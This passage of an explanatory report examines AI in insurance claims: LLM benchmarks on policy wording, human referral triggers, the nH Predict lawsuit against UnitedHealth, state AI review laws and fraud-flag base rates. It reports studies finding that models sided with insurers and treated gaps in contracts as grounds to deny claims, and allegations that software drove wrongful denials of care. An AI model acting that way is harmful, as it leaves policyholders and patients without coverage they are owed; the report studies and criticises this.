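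The best-known example comes from *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), in which a contractor had installed an in-ground trampoline and wanted his insurer to treat the work as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom of the US appeals court asked language models what the word ordinarily means and whether it could cover the trampoline. He got an unqualified yes from one model, but other prompts produced the opposite answer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that this approach assumes a single correct answer, when the word has several plausible meanings. The court did not need to settle the meaning, because the contractor had stated in his insurance application that he did no work on playground or recreational equipment. Alabama law made the application part of the policy, so a system that read only the policy form would have missed the decisive document.

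The rule makes automatic payment of a small claim easier to defend. If only the wording is in doubt and $200 is at stake, the insurer can simply pay. But the same phrase may appear in 100,000 policies, so a coverage specialist should decide how the insurer will handle it before the system pays many such claims.

### Tests on policy wording

In *Prompting from the bench* (2025), Purushothama, Min and colleagues gave 15 language models 138 short insurance disputes and asked whether the policy covered each loss. They phrased every question in nine ways, for example by replacing "yes or no" with "no or yes". Models gave the same judgment for all nine phrasings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. GPT-4 did so on five of the 138 disputes.

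Some of the phrasings would confuse people too, such as asking whether the model disagreed that the customer was not covered. But even without the four most problematic phrasings, the judgments were unanimous for only a third of the disputes.

The researchers also compared the models with more than 1,300 ordinary readers. At best, GPT-4's output predicted the majority view in 83% of disputes, using a cut-off the researchers had set from the human answers. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61%. In one dispute, a sculptor's bathtub cracked and leaked the paint she had put in it. Her policy covered a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17% of readers did.

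Most of these models were small, and all are now old. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that the best newer models are less sensitive to phrasing, though they can still give an implausible answer when they have to choose yes or no.

The best evidence in the models' favor concerns contracts in general. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) hid a term in each of three agreements and asked people and models to predict it from the rest. The models were right 88.3% of the time, and lawyers nearly 60%. Models may well be better than most adjusters at inferring what a contract was probably meant to say. But *contra proferentem* can require the insurer to pay even when its own reading is more probable, so skill at inferring the intended meaning does not remove the problem.

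Two other results suggest that the errors may favor insurers. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) asked people and models 25 questions about what is reasonable, and found that the models broadly followed human judgments but favored corporations more. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) tested models on 58 scenarios under each of ten insurance contracts. When a contract had no clause about a scenario, the models often treated the gap as a reason to deny the claim. Yet under some of the life policies, the insurer still owed the standard death benefit because there was no drug or alcohol exclusion.

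An insurer can reduce the risk by letting the model leave an ambiguous clause unresolved. *Thomson* (2026) describes a 138-item insurance test in which "it's ambiguous" is the correct answer where human readers disagreed strongly. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes an online content moderation system that checks each case against several paraphrases of the same rule and sends it to a person if the verdicts differ. An insurer could do the same with policy clauses, but consistent verdicts would not prove that a clause is clear, because a model can overlook the same reading every time.

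### Turning the policy into rules

Another approach is to have a model translate the policy into a computer program, which then applies the terms the same way every time. *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (Kant, Nabi and colleagues, 2025) first tested seven models on nine questions about a simplified hospital policy, which they answered without such a program. The models scored between 78% and 88%. Most refused cover to an off-duty police officer whose son had bitten his ankle, although the policy excluded only injuries that arose from police service.

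The researchers then gave four models an expert's outline of the facts in each claim and had them write the program. Three of the four produced programs that answered all nine questions correctly in every trial. On two longer sections of a real student health policy, the best model scored 95% and 87%, while the others scored between 37% and 72%. All these models are old, and current ones would probably do better.

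When policy wording is unclear, whoever writes the program has to choose one reading, and the program then applies that reading to every customer. The insurer should mark disputed terms so that the program refers claims that depend on them to a human reviewer for a decision.

### Tests on whole claims

*InsClaimBench* covers more of the adjuster's job. It tests six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 3,780 car, property and health claims generated from real claim materials and insurance rules. Four claims experts reviewed about a tenth of the groups of related cases.

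| Task | Six models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to pay | 74–80% | 97% |
| What happened and what caused it | 70–76% | 98% |
| Whether to pay, and the right amount | 48–73% | not reported |

The comparison somewhat favors the experts, because they had the detailed rules throughout, while the models made their payment decisions without those rules. Even so, all six models did worst on the cause of the loss, which supports sending claims like the flooded garage to an adjuster.

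The models were much better at individual rules than at whole claims. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 95.5% of the rules correctly but got every rule right in only 36.9% of claims. It was wrong in 44% of the property claims where it had to judge whether a contractual exclusion applied to an expense.

The test files were complete and consistent, unlike many real files. The scores therefore don't measure how well the models handle missing or contradictory documents, which would probably make the task harder.

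### What should send a claim to a person

Large sums, uncertain causes and disputed wording should all be referral triggers. An insurer can add seven more that are easier to detect:

- Disputed liability. If two drivers blame each other, someone has to decide whom to believe. Suncorp's *FY25 tech milestones* describes a tool that reads motor claims documents to determine who was at fault and how much each party should contribute. This is useful preparation, but a person should decide if a driver contests the result.
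- Injury. Treatment can last for years, so the first medical bill is a poor guide to the final cost.
- Missing or contradictory documents. The system can ask once for a missing invoice. If two documents disagree, a person needs to find out which is right.
- A lawyer or a complaint. The claimant already disputes how the insurer has handled the claim, and the insurer may have to defend it in court. Lawyers who represent policyholders argue in Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling* that insurers' settings for AI may conflict with their duty of good faith.
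- A vulnerable claimant. Someone who is seriously ill or recently bereaved may not notice an underpayment or have the energy to contest it. A person should get in touch, but a payment that the insurer clearly owes should not wait for the call.
- A new policy form. The insurer has no past claims under the new wording, so it cannot know whether the system's confidence scores are calibrated for it. Adjusters should decide the early claims.
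- An unusual event. Claims from a record flood may look nothing like the claims on which the insurer tested the system. Libatique (2026), in *IAG bets on agentic AI where conduct risk is highest*, reports that the Australian insurer IAG is working with OpenAI on claims from natural disasters, an area that regulators are watching especially closely.

These triggers delay claims by sending them to human review. If each applied to 5% of claims independently of the others, together they would refer 30% of claims. The insurer can limit the delay by referring only the disputed part of a claim and paying the rest.

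An insurer should also be careful about treating fewer referrals as a success. Suncorp introduced a tool that answers its home claims staff's questions about policy documents, and expected it to halve the number of coverage questions they referred to support teams, according to iTnews' *Suncorp creates a "clear execution roadmap" for agentic AI*. That saves time if the answers are right, but specialists are less likely to notice any that are wrong.

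### When new facts arrive

A claim can pass every test and then change before it is paid. Suppose the owner of the flooded garage first reports storm damage and claims only AUD 1,200 for rugs. The system approves the claim on Monday and schedules payment for Wednesday. On Tuesday, the insurer receives a plumber's report of heavy corrosion in the pipe, and the owner files a second claim for AUD 18,000 for the retaining wall. The cause is now uncertain, and the linked claims total AUD 19,200.

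The insurer can catch this only if approval stays provisional until the payment is sent. Each new document, message or linked claim should put the payment on hold and restart the routing rule from its first test. The payment system should check for a hold immediately before the transfer. In this case, the rule would stop at the value limit and send both claims to an adjuster, along with the plumber's report and the reason for the referral.

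A model that rereads an updated file can still misjudge the claim. *InsClaimBench* included pairs of claims that differed in selected facts, and the models read each file afresh. When a changed fact should have reversed a judgment about eligibility, cause or coverage, the models got the new judgment wrong 29% to 40% of the time, even though they had been right about the original claim. Fixed triggers are safer for facts the insurer knows are important, such as an injury or a second claim from the same event.

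If new facts arrive after payment, the system should reopen the claim and leave the next step to an adjuster. The claimant may be owed more money. If the insurer paid too much, asking for the excess back takes money from the claimant just as a reduced payment does, so a person should make that decision too.

Once an adjuster has a claim, only an adjuster should be able to return it to automated processing. Otherwise a later document could raise the confidence score above the minimum, and the system might pay or close the claim before anyone resolves the question that sent it to review.

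## Claims that turn on medical judgment

Claims adjusters usually lack the training to decide whether a patient still needs nursing care, so health insurers send such questions to clinicians. Insurers also use software that predicts how much care a patient will need, so they have to decide how much a prediction may influence the decision to refuse a claim.

### A prediction of 17 days

Suppose an 82-year-old woman breaks her hip and moves from the hospital to a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing and rehabilitation. A model compares her with 100 past patients of similar age, diagnosis and mobility, and predicts that she will stay 17 days, the average for those patients. Of the 100, 40 stayed 10 days, 40 stayed 17 days and 20 stayed 31 days.

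On day 12, her surgical wound becomes infected, and she needs intravenous antibiotics until day 26. The model made its prediction on the day she arrived, so it did not take the infection into account. If the insurer stops paying on day 17, she still has nine days of treatment left.

The insurer could rerun the model with the infection included and might get 28 days. That estimate would be better, but still an average of patients who recovered at different speeds. Even among patients with no complications, typical care can be a poor guide to individual need. If the 100 past patients needed all the care they received, an insurer that stopped paying for everyone on day 17 would have cut off 20 of them two weeks early.

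The model also predicts how long a patient will stay, based on how long past patients stayed, but the insurer has to decide whether the stay is covered. Medicare, the federal health program mainly for people aged 65 and over, covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility if the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only there. Past patients may have left because they recovered, because a relative could look after them, or because an insurer stopped paying. In the last case, the model is trained on the insurer's past refusals. If insurers then end stays when the model predicts, the new data will seem to confirm the predictions.

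A prediction is still useful for ordering a walker or arranging a home nurse in time. The system can also use it to approve a request without human review, for example if the woman's doctor asks for 14 days and the model predicts 17. If the doctor asks for 26 days, a clinician has to read her current records and determine what care she needs now.

### Clinical triggers for review

If a clinician already reviews every medical denial, a clinical trigger mainly determines which clinician reviews the case and what they must read. Four triggers are especially important.

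A patient with several conditions resembles few past patients, and the conditions can affect each other. Kidney disease, for example, may rule out the usual antibiotic for a wound infection. The system can count active diagnoses and send complex cases to a physician who treats such patients.

A request may also depart from a clinical guideline. Suppose a guideline recommends six weeks of physical therapy before a scan for back pain, but a doctor wants the scan today. The doctor may have overlooked the guideline, or the patient may have lost feeling in a leg. Software can detect the departure, but a clinician should judge the reason for it.

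If the treating doctor disagrees with the proposed decision, the reviewer should speak to the doctor and respond to the specific objection, because the doctor has examined the patient and the reviewer usually has not. The disagreement calls for careful review but does not settle the case, since doctors can be wrong and a facility that charges by the day has a financial interest in a longer stay.

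A decision to end coverage for care already under way is the most urgent trigger for human review, because the patient may have only a couple of days to appeal or make other arrangements. Federal guidance from 2024 allows insurers that provide Medicare benefits to use software to predict the length of a stay, but they may not end coverage based on the prediction alone and must first reassess the patient's condition.

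### How UnitedHealth says it uses nH Predict

A lawsuit over this kind of prediction centers on a tool called nH Predict. naviHealth manages post-acute care, meaning care after a hospital stay, for Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans through which many people get their Medicare benefits. It began working for the insurer UnitedHealthcare's plans in July 2019, and UnitedHealthcare's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, acquired it in May 2020.

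UnitedHealth described the nH Predict tool in a court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). For a patient in a skilled nursing facility, the tool estimates the length of the stay, the intensity of therapy, how much function the patient will regain, the chance of a return to the hospital, and the help the patient will need after leaving. It also estimates where similar patients went when they left.

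According to the filing, naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists. They can approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot determine that care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians. UnitedHealth says that only these physicians deny care on medical grounds, that they assess each patient individually, and that they do not rely on nH Predict. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker's, reports that a spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health services business, called the tool a guide to the help a patient may need.

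This division of work is sensible if it operates as described. But the filing also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a stay should continue, although they make the final choice. At each review, the coordinator either extends the stay or refers it to a medical director.

Even on UnitedHealth's account, the prediction can affect when a patient is at risk of losing coverage. A coordinator might schedule a review for day 15 if the tool predicts 17 days, but wait until day 24 if it predicts 26. The tool would still influence which cases were referred to a physician, and how early, even if the physician judged each one independently.

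### What the patients allege

Patients and the estates of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth admits that Lokken had a plan from one of its affiliates and entered a hospital in May 2022, and that medical records show a fractured leg and ankle. It also admits that the plan did not cover the services he received after the denial, but it denies liability.

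The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict model in place of medical professionals and overrode the judgment of patients' own doctors. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit* reports that they also allege the company knew the model had a 90% error rate and that only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal. The court has not decided whether any of these allegations are true.

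The 90% figure is based on how often denials were reversed on appeal, so it is not an error rate for all denials. If patients appeal 0.2% of 10,000 denials and win 90% of those appeals, the insurer reverses 18 denials. The 9,980 patients who did not appeal may have had equally strong cases or much weaker ones.

### What appeal reversals can show

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services reviewed June 2024 requests to 19 Medicare Advantage insurers. Its report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), found that the insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

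If people appeal 18% of denials and 95% of those appeals succeed, 171 of every 1,000 denials are reversed. The share of denials that were wrong could then be anywhere from 17.1%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to 99.1%, if every unappealed denial was wrong. The appeal data alone cannot narrow that range, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

An insurer may reverse a denial because the first reviewer misjudged the evidence, the hospital sent missing notes, or the patient became sicker. Still, insurers had little reason to reverse 95% of these denials unless something had gone wrong in the first review, even if the mistake was refusing care before obtaining the records. HHS OIG concluded that some patients had initially been refused medically necessary care, and it raised concerns about the denials that nobody appealed.

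naviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. These figures seem to support the lawsuit, but they concern admissions, and UnitedHealth says that coordinators stopped using nH Predict in any part of those reviews in May 2023. If so, naviHealth made these denials without the tool.

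naviHealth's denial rates were far higher for two other types of facility. It refused 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation facilities, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, from Becker's. UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either type, and the magistrate judge in the lawsuit accepted this on the evidence available to her. Other insurers and contractors also refused many of these requests. Across all 19 insurers, the rates were 65% and 54%, as KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* reports.

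Insurers reversed a smaller share of these denials on appeal, 36% for long-term hospitals and 43% for rehabilitation, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. The lower figures could mean that the first decisions were better or that the insurers were less willing to change them. Finding out would require independent physicians to review a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed.

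### The Senate report

Investigators for the Democratic majority on the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. Their report, *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), found that UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of prior authorization requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities in 2022 was nine times the 2019 rate.

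In early 2021, UnitedHealthcare tested a model for authorizing care automatically, and the minutes of an internal meeting recorded faster reviews and more denials. According to the minutes, the extra denials came from evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. That could be true, but an insurer would need independent doctors to check those denials before relying on the explanation. A committee tentatively approved the model the following month.

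In December 2022, a working group at the company discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to correct weak denials before sending them, or to find patients who are unlikely to appeal. In the second case, its reversal rate would fall even if its decisions became worse.

The report does not establish that software caused the rise in denials. The investigators called the data troubling whether predictive technology or human discretion was responsible. Humana's experience suggests that people alone can produce a similar rise. Its denial rate for long-term acute care hospital requests rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after reviewers attended training sessions on those requests. The investigators could not determine how much Humana used automation to deny care.

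The CVS documents show how an insurer's financial goals can affect its choice of model. CVS tested a model designed to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it jeopardized profits by approving too many cases the company thought it should deny. In the cost formula used earlier, CVS counted the loss from a mistaken approval, but not necessarily the harm to a patient from a mistaken refusal.

### What the court has decided so far

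On February 13, 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith continue. UnitedHealth had stated in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the court can examine whether the company kept that promise without ruling on how much care each patient needed.

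The case therefore depends on whether UnitedHealth's clinicians made the decisions, as promised, or software in effect made them. Either side could win whether or not the denials were medically right.

On March 9, 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents about how the company developed and used nH Predict, the savings it expected in post-acute care from buying naviHealth, and the work of its internal AI review board (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). The company does not have to hand over nH Predict's source code, data or underlying medical guidelines.

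The company must also produce documents about how it evaluated and paid care coordinators and medical directors. These may be some of the most useful evidence in the case, because if a manager judged coordinators by how closely patients' stays matched the predictions, the tool could strongly influence the outcome even though a physician signed every denial. The order makes no finding that this happened, and whether nH Predict decided coverage remains to be resolved later in the case.

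The plaintiffs want damages both for denied benefits and for what patients overpaid for their plans. They argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members would have paid less had they known how UnitedHealth used nH Predict. The company asked to add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar customers from challenging prices they paid under rates filed with a regulator. Elkins allowed this on September 1, according to the *Minute Entry* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, and UnitedHealth filed its new answer three days later.

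The court had not certified the case as a class action by then. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to request certification and set a trial-ready date of December 2027. Elkins has since invited the parties to propose extensions, so both dates may slip.

### UMR's alleged bulk denials

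The US Labor Department accused UMR, another UnitedHealth subsidiary, of denying claims in bulk. UMR processes claims for health plans in which employers pay their workers' medical costs themselves. The department's *Complaint* (2023) says UMR served at least 2,136 such plans and makes two main allegations.

The first concerns emergency room visits. For most of about 371 plans, UMR allegedly paid a claim if at least one of its diagnosis codes was on a list and denied it without further review if none was. But the law requires plans to consider whether a person with average medical knowledge could reasonably have thought the symptoms were an emergency. Someone with crushing chest pain may turn out to have heartburn, but that diagnosis does not show that going to the hospital was unreasonable.

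The department's second allegation is that UMR denied every claim for urine drug tests from August 2015 to August 2018, although the plans covered the tests when medically necessary. UMR then began paying for tests in emergency rooms and urgent care centers, after finding that 98% of its denials of emergency room tests were overturned on appeal. It allegedly continued to deny all claims for tests done elsewhere. UMR should have responded to the 98% reversal rate by reviewing the whole policy, including denials that few patients had appealed.

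A federal judge approved a settlement on March 19, 2025, according to Law360's *Consent Order Worth More Than $20M Resolves Suit Against TPA* (2025). UMR agreed to pay at least $20.25 million plus a penalty. Patients with eligible drug-test claims were to receive $68.85 each, and up to $103.27 more if they provided documents, according to Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Settles With Labor Department for $20 Million* (2025). UMR also agreed to reprocess emergency room claims and to stop using the disputed procedures, which UnitedHealth said it no longer used. The case ended without a trial, so the department's account of UMR's conduct remains an allegation.

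An insurer could use the same diagnosis list safely by changing how it handles claims that do not match it. It could automatically pay a claim with a heart attack code and send one with a heartburn code to a clinician, who would read what the patient reported on arrival.

### What the rules require of a reviewer

US rules on medical denials differ in how much they require of the person who makes the decision. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) describes several of the newest state laws. The table also includes the federal rule for Medicare Advantage and some earlier state laws.

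| Rule | In effect from | What it requires for a medical denial |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | January 1, 2024 | A physician or other professional with relevant expertise reviews it |
| California SB 1120 | January 1, 2025 | A physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issues decides |
| Illinois HB 2472 | January 1, 2025 | A "clinical peer" decides, and an automated process cannot be the only basis |
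| Texas SB 815 | September 1, 2025 | An automated system may not make the decision, even in part |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 1, 2025 | AI may not replace the health care provider's role in the decision |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 1, 2026 | A medical director reviews each case and uses independent medical judgment |
| Georgia SB 544 | January 1, 2027 | A licensed provider reviews and approves a denial that AI proposes |
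| Utah SB 319 | January 1, 2027 | A professional uses independent judgment, separate from AI recommendations |

Georgia's wording would allow a reviewer to start with the AI's proposed denial and look for a reason to disagree. Utah's and Arizona's stricter rules require the reviewer to reach an independent medical judgment. For the woman with the infected wound, a reviewer in Utah would need to decide from her records whether she still needs daily skilled care, not just check that 17 days is a normal stay for a broken hip.

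California's rule and the Medicare Advantage rule both require the reviewer to have expertise relevant to the case, so an eye doctor would be a poor choice to review a hip fracture. A rule that requires only a license gives the patient less protection.

Texas has the strictest wording on software, but it is hard to say how far "in part" extends. The phrase presumably covers a system that recommends a denial for a doctor to sign. It is less clear whether it covers a system that only helps coordinators choose the review date, as nH Predict does.

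None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review, although doctors at the insurer Cigna reportedly signed off on denials in seconds (see a later section). Some states instead collect data that could reveal a problem. Since June 1, 2026, Maryland has required insurers to report every quarter how many adverse decisions they made, for which types of service, and whether they used AI or other software. The commissioner can investigate if adverse decisions increase significantly. Similar reports might have drawn attention to UnitedHealthcare's rising denials before the Senate investigation did.

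### Payment at a lower billing code

An insurer can also reduce a payment by downcoding, which means paying a claim at a lower billing code than the provider submitted. For example, a doctor might bill $180 for a complex visit, and the insurer might pay $110, the rate for a simple one.

Software can flag a claim billed at a higher code because the diagnosis usually needs only a short visit. But the medical record may show that the patient also had two other conditions and a bad reaction to a drug, which would justify the code. As with the length of a nursing stay, the typical case does not establish what this patient needed.

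Indiana's HB 1271, in effect since July 1, 2026, prohibits insurers from downcoding a claim solely on the basis of AI without having a health professional review the patient's record. This requirement is unusually specific about what the reviewer must read. The law also prohibits providers from using AI to submit claims unless they or a billing professional review the claims.

Most of the other laws focus on decisions about whether care is medically necessary, so they may not cover downcoding. An insurer can avoid the uncertainty by treating a lower code as a reduced payment and sending the claim to someone who can read the clinical notes.

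### Patients whom state laws do not protect

Many workers get little benefit from these state laws because the federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) exempts private employers' self-insured plans from most state insurance rules. An employer with a self-insured plan pays its workers' medical bills from its own funds and often hires a company such as UMR to process the claims. Most people with employer coverage are in self-insured plans, according to KFF.

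Two patients in Phoenix could therefore have the same surgeon and operation, and insurance cards from the same company, but different rights. Arizona requires a medical director to review a medical denial if the company insures the patient's plan, but that requirement probably does not apply if the patient's employer is self-insured.

ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but the Labor Department has not explained what this means when a plan uses AI. The department's rules require the plan to consult a suitably trained health professional when a patient appeals a denial based on medical judgment. They do not clearly require one for the first decision, so a patient who never appeals may never have a clinician look at the case.

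Enforcement can also be slow. The alleged drug-test denials at UMR began in August 2015, and the department sued eight years later. In 2025, many insurers pledged that medical professionals would review prior authorization denials involving clinical issues, but the pledge is voluntary. An employer can make this review mandatory by writing it into its contract with the claims administrator, along with a right to audit a random sample of denials.

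### Denials called administrative

State laws on medical review may also not cover denials that an insurer classifies as administrative, such as those based on a plan's exclusions. But some exclusions depend on medical facts. Eyelid surgery, for example, may be cosmetic for one patient and restore another's field of vision. A system that matches the procedure code to a list of exclusions would deny both claims, and the insurer could classify both denials as administrative.

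A request for missing records can have a similar effect. In October 2019, UMR allegedly stopped coding its drug-test denials as lack of medical necessity and began coding them as a need for more information from the provider. The patient still had no coverage, but the stated reason was no longer a medical judgment.

The routing rule should ignore this label too, and send a denial to a clinician whenever a fact about the patient's health could change the answer. A denial based on the date a policy ended doesn't need a clinician, because no medical record could change that date. A denial of eyelid surgery should go to a clinician, as should a denial over a missing record that might show why a patient needed a drug test.

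### Medicare's own test of AI review

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays providers directly, has long required much less prior authorization than private plans. In January 2026, it began testing AI-assisted review in six states through a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. Technology companies review requests for selected services, including skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and a type of knee surgery. A provider who does not seek approval in advance faces a review before Medicare pays.

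The selected services cover a narrower range than post-acute care, and Medicare already has written coverage criteria for many of them. Software can check whether a patient has had a required test or tried another treatment first. A licensed clinician must make any decision that a request does not meet the criteria, so the pilot divides the work in basically the same way as the state laws.

The companies' pay is a stronger reason for concern, because they receive a share of the money that Medicare saves when they prevent payment for inappropriate care. If the share were 10%, a company could earn $1,000 by stopping a $10,000 procedure and nothing by approving it. Medicare adjusts the payments for the quality of the companies' work, but the adjustment would have to be large and well measured to offset that incentive.

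KFF described the pilot in May 2026 without giving any results. Lower spending would not show that the pilot was working, because wrongful refusals also save money. Medicare could check the decisions by having doctors who do not share in the savings review random samples of approvals and refusals. Medicare should also count patients whose providers withdrew a request or never resubmitted it, since they may have gone without care and would not appear in the appeal figures.

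## What a fraud flag should trigger

A fraud score, like a predicted nursing stay, compares one case with many past ones and cannot show what happened in this one. If the score is above the insurer's limit, the system flags the claim and removes it from automatic processing. How the insurer should then treat the claimant depends largely on how often its flags are right.

### What fraud models look at

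Insurers usually combine several methods to flag possible fraud. Fixed rules catch known warning signs, such as a theft in the first week of a policy. Statistical models compare a claim with past claims that investigators marked as fraudulent. Network analysis finds links between claims, for example when two strangers give the same phone number. Other software searches for reused wording or photographs. The US insurer State Farm has disclosed that it licenses a system that searches the text of its claims records for possible fraud, according to Huskey and Wynn's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023), part of a lawsuit covered below.

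Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A burglary may happen by coincidence soon after a policy begins, and two strangers may share a phone number because the same repairer filled in both forms.

Fraud scores are not always calibrated, so a score of 80 out of 100 may only mean that the claim ranks above most others. To turn the score into a probability, the insurer has to look at how past claims with that score turned out. Its records may be unreliable for this, because they often contain an investigator's opinion rather than a court's finding and cover only investigated claims.

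This gap in the records can make a bias grow. Suppose two districts each produce 1,000 claims, of which 20 are fraudulent. The insurer investigates 100 randomly chosen claims in the first district and 50 in the second, and finds two frauds in the first and one in the second. A model trained on those totals without adjusting for the number of investigations will estimate that fraud is twice as common in the first district and direct even more investigations there. The complaint quotes the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, warning that "You can't find fraud in a claim you don't investigate."

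### Why most flagged claimants can be honest

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 (2%) are fraudulent. Its model flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 160 fraudulent claims and 490 of the 9,800 honest ones, so about three in four of the 650 flagged claims are honest.

The model is not a bad one, since it treats 95% of honest claimants correctly. But there are 49 honest claims for every fraudulent one, so even a small error rate among them produces more flags than all the fraud does. The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

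| Fraudulent claims | Fraud caught | Honest claims flagged | True flags | False flags | Flagged claimants who are honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 5% | 160 | 490 | 75% |
| 2% | 50% | 1% | 100 | 98 | 49% |
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 800 | 450 | 36% |
| 0.5% | 80% | 5% | 40 | 498 | 93% |

The second row shows the effect of raising the score needed for a flag. The insurer flags far fewer honest people but misses half the fraud, and about half of its flags are still wrong.

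Fraud may be more common than 2%. SAS's *Insurers grapple with new fraud threat* cites an estimate of about one in 10 for property insurance, although SAS sells fraud detection software. Even at that rate, more than a third of the flagged claimants would be honest.

Following up a flag can still make sense even though most flagged claims are honest. If each fraudulent claim is for $2,000 and a first check costs $50, checking all 650 flagged claims costs $32,500, while the 160 fraudulent ones total $320,000. The case for checking is strong if the check is quick and does little harm to the 490 honest claimants.

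### What a flag can justify

A fraud flag justifies a short pause in payment, a request for a specific document, and, if the claimant's response leaves real doubt, a referral to the special investigation unit. An honest claimant can tolerate all three if they end soon.

A fraud flag does not justify a denial. An insurer that refused all 650 flagged claims would wrongly deny 490 honest customers to stop 160 frauds. For 95% of the denials to be correct, the model could flag no more than eight of the 9,800 honest claimants while still catching 160 frauds. That is a false positive rate of less than 0.1%, and the insurer would need very good evidence to believe it.

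A second model will still flag some honest claims. Suppose the insurer runs another model, with the same accuracy and completely independent errors, on the 650 flagged claims. It flags 128 of the frauds again and about 25 of the honest claims, so about one in six claims flagged twice is honest. Two real models would probably do worse, because they tend to use the same data and make the same mistakes.

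The score is also a poor reason to cancel a policy or report a customer to other insurers, because either can affect the customer for years. To deny a claim, an investigator needs evidence about that claim, such as a repairer's statement that the invoice is forged.

### A graded response

Suppose the system flags the $1,400 burst-hose claim from the earlier examples because the plumber's invoice has the same number as one from another household. The insurer could respond in stages, each with a time limit and a way to return the claim to payment. The limits below are suggestions, and any shorter legal deadline takes priority.

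| Stage | Who acts | Time limit | What returns the claim to payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause and data check | The system | 1 business day | A data error explains the flag |
| One specific question | An adjuster | 5 business days, not counting the wait for a reply | The answer resolves the doubt |
| Investigation | The special investigation unit | 30 days | Investigators find no evidence of fraud beyond the flag |
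| One extension | A manager outside the unit | 15 days | The missing evidence does not arrive or does not show fraud |

In the first stage, the system checks whether it misread the invoice number. If it did not, an adjuster calls the plumber. If he explains that he copied an old invoice and forgot to change the number, he sends a corrected one and the insurer pays that week. If he has no record of the job, the adjuster refers the claim to investigators and gives that as the reason.

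Along with the score, the referral should state the fact that needs explaining, such as "The plumber has no record of this job," so that the investigator can check whether it is true. An investigator who sees only "fraud score 87" has nothing to check and may start looking for anything that suggests fraud.

Suppose the adjusters' checks clear 80% of the honest claimants in the group of 650 and, by mistake, 10% of the dishonest ones. The investigators then receive 144 fraudulent claims and 98 honest ones. Four in ten of the people they investigate are still honest, so the investigators need time limits as much as the adjusters do.

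An investigation with no time limit can have the same effect as a denial, as can repeated requests for documents. The law sets some limits. Illinois, for example, requires insurers to try in good faith to settle promptly once it is reasonably clear that they owe the money. But an insurer can argue that its liability is unclear while an investigation is open, so it should set its own deadline for finishing the investigation.

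When the last limit expires, the insurer should pay unless a person has found grounds to refuse. Dishonest claimants might stall until then, so time the insurer spends waiting for a claimant's answer should not count toward the limit. The rule will still let some fraud through, but the insurer can try to recover the money if evidence turns up later. It cannot easily make up for leaving a family with a ruined floor for three months.

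Once investigators clear a claim, the insurer should record that result and remove the flag so that it does not raise the fraud score of the customer's next claim. The insurer also should not count abandoned claims as confirmed fraud when it trains the next model, because some honest people give up on their claims.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

The best-documented case of a computer system going straight from a flag to a penalty comes from public benefits. In late 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). A state report described it as designed to run "without human intervention", according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016).

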